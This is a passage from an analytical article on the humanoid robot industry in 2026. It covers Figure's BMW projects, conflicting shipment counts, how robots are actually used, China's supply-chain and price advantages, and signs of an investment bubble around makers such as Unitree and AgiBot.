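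Adcock said the article was full of "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and threatened to sue for defamation, but no lawsuit has publicly followed, according to The Mimic. In June an interviewer asked him whether the BMW project was a pilot or had commercial value. Temkin (2025) reports in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* that Adcock talked about the technical benefits of having robots in a factory without giving specifics.

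BMW has since backed Figure's main result. Torka confirms in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months. The remaining dispute is about the timing and scale of Adcock's claims in early 2025. BMW's version is more convincing on that point, because one robot practicing after hours does not support the claim of a fleet running operations from end to end.

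In 2026 BMW brought in Figure 03 for a second project, parts sequencing, which is the job Hyundai plans to give Atlas in 2028. Figure could have two years of experience with the job by then, although BMW has so far announced the start of the project but no results.

### How many humanoids are there?

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. The highest count is more than twice the lowest:

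| Who counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |
| Committee of 100 (China) | more than 40,000 from China alone |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three of these counts, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports the fourth. The largest comes from a Chinese industry committee's report, which *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) summarizes. The counts probably differ partly because they define humanoids differently. Counterpoint Research (2026) includes wheeled robots from the Chinese company Galbot, which a stricter tracker would leave out.

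The trackers agree that AgiBot led in the first half and Unitree came second. Their volumes were far larger than those of Tesla, Figure and Agility (GDN Online, 2026). Shipments grew faster in the third quarter, when Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids, bringing its total for the first nine months to more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

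### Why units shipped are a poor measure

In a shipment count, a robot that dances at a shopping mall for an hour a week counts the same as one that loads parts for ten hours a day. Figure's two robots at BMW would add only two to the total.

According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or data production. Another 19% went to reception and guiding, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Manufacturing and warehousing together accounted for about 4,000 robots, including pilots.

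Data production is the least familiar of these uses. A company or local government fills a hall with humanoids, and operators steer them through tasks to record training data. These robots save no labor and are an investment in future robots. If the control policies trained on the data are poor, the buyers will have little reason to order more.

Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue over nine months, while manufacturing and similar uses brought in 2.64%, according to 虎嗅网. A university may buy one of Unitree's G1 robots to study walking, so its order is not evidence that a factory could use the robot.

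Some analysts give industry a much larger share than 13%. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments, but "commercial" may include rented robot dancers and shop greeters, which would explain most of the gap. Helen Fang of HSBC estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand. Her estimate is harder to reconcile with 13%, unless she includes robots that collect data in factories.

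Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were really working. He thinks customers bought most of the rest for entertainment.

The table below compares the main makers. The unit figures for the three Chinese companies combine Counterpoint Research's first-half counts with its third-quarter market shares, as listed in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

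| Maker | Units | Paying customers | Tasks | Autonomy | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 14,300 shipped in nine months | theme parks, shops, electronics and car-parts plants | shows, guiding, some line work | varies; partly steered at CES | September 2026 |
| Unitree | about 11,200 shipped in nine months | mostly universities and laboratories | research, shows | depends on the buyer's software | September 2026 |
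| UBTech | about 4,100 shipped in nine months | car and electronics plants, Airbus | factory work, reception | no intervention rate published | September 2026 |
| Agility | 3 at GXO, 3 to 8 at Schaeffler, 7 contracted at Toyota Canada | the same three | moving totes and parts | autonomous on set tasks; no intervention rate published | October 2026 |
| Figure | 2 in the first BMW project | BMW, terms undisclosed | loading sheet metal, now sequencing | autonomous, according to Figure; no intervention rate published | 2025 and 2026 |
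| Apptronik | no count; up to 1,000 under GXO's letter | Mercedes-Benz, terms undisclosed | sequencing brackets | autonomous, 96% success | November 2026 |
| Boston Dynamics | no count for Atlas | Hyundai, its owner | training for sequencing | autonomous sorting at CES, with engineers ready to step in | December 2026 |

UBTech shipped about three times as many robots in the third quarter as in the first half. It had just added the U1 series for reception and guiding, so the increase may have little to do with its factory robots.

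AgiBot says more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories, about 5% of the 20,000 it has sold. That is still far more than any American company, except perhaps Tesla, can offer. In one factory trial, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the time to make a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Nexithon Technologies attributes the G2 to a company called PIABOT, but it was probably AgiBot's, because AgiBot has a robot of the same name and a partnership with a car-parts maker.

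The trial is impressive if the count is right. By the rule used earlier for falls, 2,283 attempts without a failure suggest an error rate below about 0.13%. Boston Dynamics has published nothing comparable for Atlas. But the trial lasted only one shift, and a short task at a fixed station is much easier than sequencing parts from many containers.

### China's advantages, and Playter's warning

Chinese companies can buy almost everything they need close to home. Tao and Zhang describe a domestic industry that covers chips, components and complete robots. Large orders also make parts cheaper. Liu Wuyue, founder of the Beijing force-sensor maker Bluepoint Touch, says big customers are now ordering sensors on the scale of 100,000 (胡, 2026, *机器人融资调整，部分VC“收手”了*). Hyundai Mobis, by comparison, won't start supplying actuators for Atlas until 2028.

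The price advantage is largest for small robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. lists Unitree's cheapest humanoid at $4,900, the G1 at $13,500 and the H2 at $29,900, all before tax and shipping. Outside estimates for Atlas start at $130,000. But a G1 cannot lift a 30-kilogram part, so a carmaker would not be choosing between it and Atlas.

UBTech is a fairer comparison because it makes full-size robots for factories. It sold 921 of them in the first half of 2026 for 590.3 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan ($96,000) each. That revenue includes services, so the robots alone cost less. Even so, the price gap between Atlas and a Chinese factory humanoid may be much smaller than the gap between Atlas and the G1.

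The Chinese government helps both makers and buyers. Humanoids are part of its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 (Fortune, 2026), and officials want the country to be able to deploy them by the ten thousand by the end of 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that government platforms accounted for 20.6% of the winning bids for robot projects in the first half of the year, and education and research for 55.5%. This support lets companies learn by building thousands of robots, but it makes it harder to tell how many customers would pay without it.

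From December 29, China will require export licenses for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software. This could slow Chinese sales abroad and hurt foreign makers that depend on Chinese joints. The rule should affect Atlas less than Tesla's Optimus, because Hyundai plans to make Atlas's actuators within the group, while Tesla has been looking for suppliers in China.

Playter considered China a serious threat. "Technically, I believe we remain in the lead," he told CBS News before CES, in remarks that The Robot Report quotes. But he said Boston Dynamics could fall behind "simply through the scale of investment."

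The first half of his judgment is plausible for whole-body strength and movement, where Boston Dynamics has published detailed results, but less convincing for factory work, where the G2's error-free shift is stronger evidence than anything Boston Dynamics has released. The second half has held up well. Investors put as much as $4.6 billion into humanoid developers worldwide in 2025. In the first six months of 2026, Chinese companies in embodied AI, a broader field that covers robots and the AI that controls them, raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $14 billion), nearly 40 times Boston Dynamics' 2025 loss.

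### Is it a bubble?

Much of the worry about a bubble comes from the industry's own investors. Wang Huadong of the venture firm Matrix Partners China, an early backer of Unitree, said first investments of hundreds of millions of yuan in new robot companies had never been seen before in Chinese business, even at the height of the mobile internet boom. He expected the wave of stock listings to mark the peak.

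Unitree's shares went on sale at 150.80 yuan on August 19, 2026, and reached 1,100 yuan the same day, valuing the company at as much as 444.9 billion yuan. They fell to about 405 yuan in mid-October and recovered to about 746 by December 1. At that price, Unitree is worth roughly 300 billion yuan ($45 billion), more than ten times Boston Dynamics' valuation in SoftBank's sale.

Unitree is one of the few profitable humanoid makers. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 at 387 million yuan, almost four times as much as a year earlier. But if profits continue at that rate for a full year, investors are paying nearly 600 times annual earnings. That price makes sense only if Unitree sells far more robots, and its current customers in research and education are unlikely to need that many.

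Private funding for embodied AI companies in China has already cooled. They raised 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, down from a quarterly average of 46.8 billion in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* (2026). Yicai Global reported in November that only two companies raised more than a billion yuan between the start of October and mid-November, compared with 25 deals of that size in the first half. More than 20 robot companies went bankrupt or closed within 19 months, 虎嗅网 reports. One of them, in Nanjing, stopped work eight months after its founding and left wages unpaid.

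胡 reports that investors have become warier of startups that develop only AI models for robots, partly because general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 can now control robots too. These models are still slow at it and often fail at tasks that depend on touch. Investors continue to fund makers of sensors and robot hands, as well as companies whose robots have a clear use.

Liu, the sensor maker, calls the cooling in investment healthy because investors now look for robots in use instead of impressive demonstrations. Liu's company has just raised several hundred million yuan, so Liu has benefited from this shift. Still, the fall in funding does not necessarily mean demand fell, since shipments kept growing while investment declined.

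Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 in 2026, but IDC counted more than 19,000 in the first half alone, and the strong third quarter probably took the total past the forecast by September. IDC (2026) predicts more than 510,000 a year worldwide by 2030. Shipments would have to grow by almost 80% a year for four years to reach that level from the 50,000 or so that Counterpoint Research expects for 2026.

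Rodney Brooks doubts that humanoids can soon do skilled work at a profit, and growth in parks and shops does not show that they can. The best evidence against his view so far is the repeat projects at GXO and BMW, because both companies saw a humanoid at work for months and then asked for more. Neither has said that the robots cost less than the workers they replace, and GXO has said that its robots do not yet pay for themselves.

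The research firm GGII expects at least 15% of China's humanoid makers to fail or be acquired within three years. China has more than 200 such companies, so about 170 would remain. A shakeout would affect Boston Dynamics less than it would affect most of its rivals, because Hyundai covers its losses and has promised to buy its robots.
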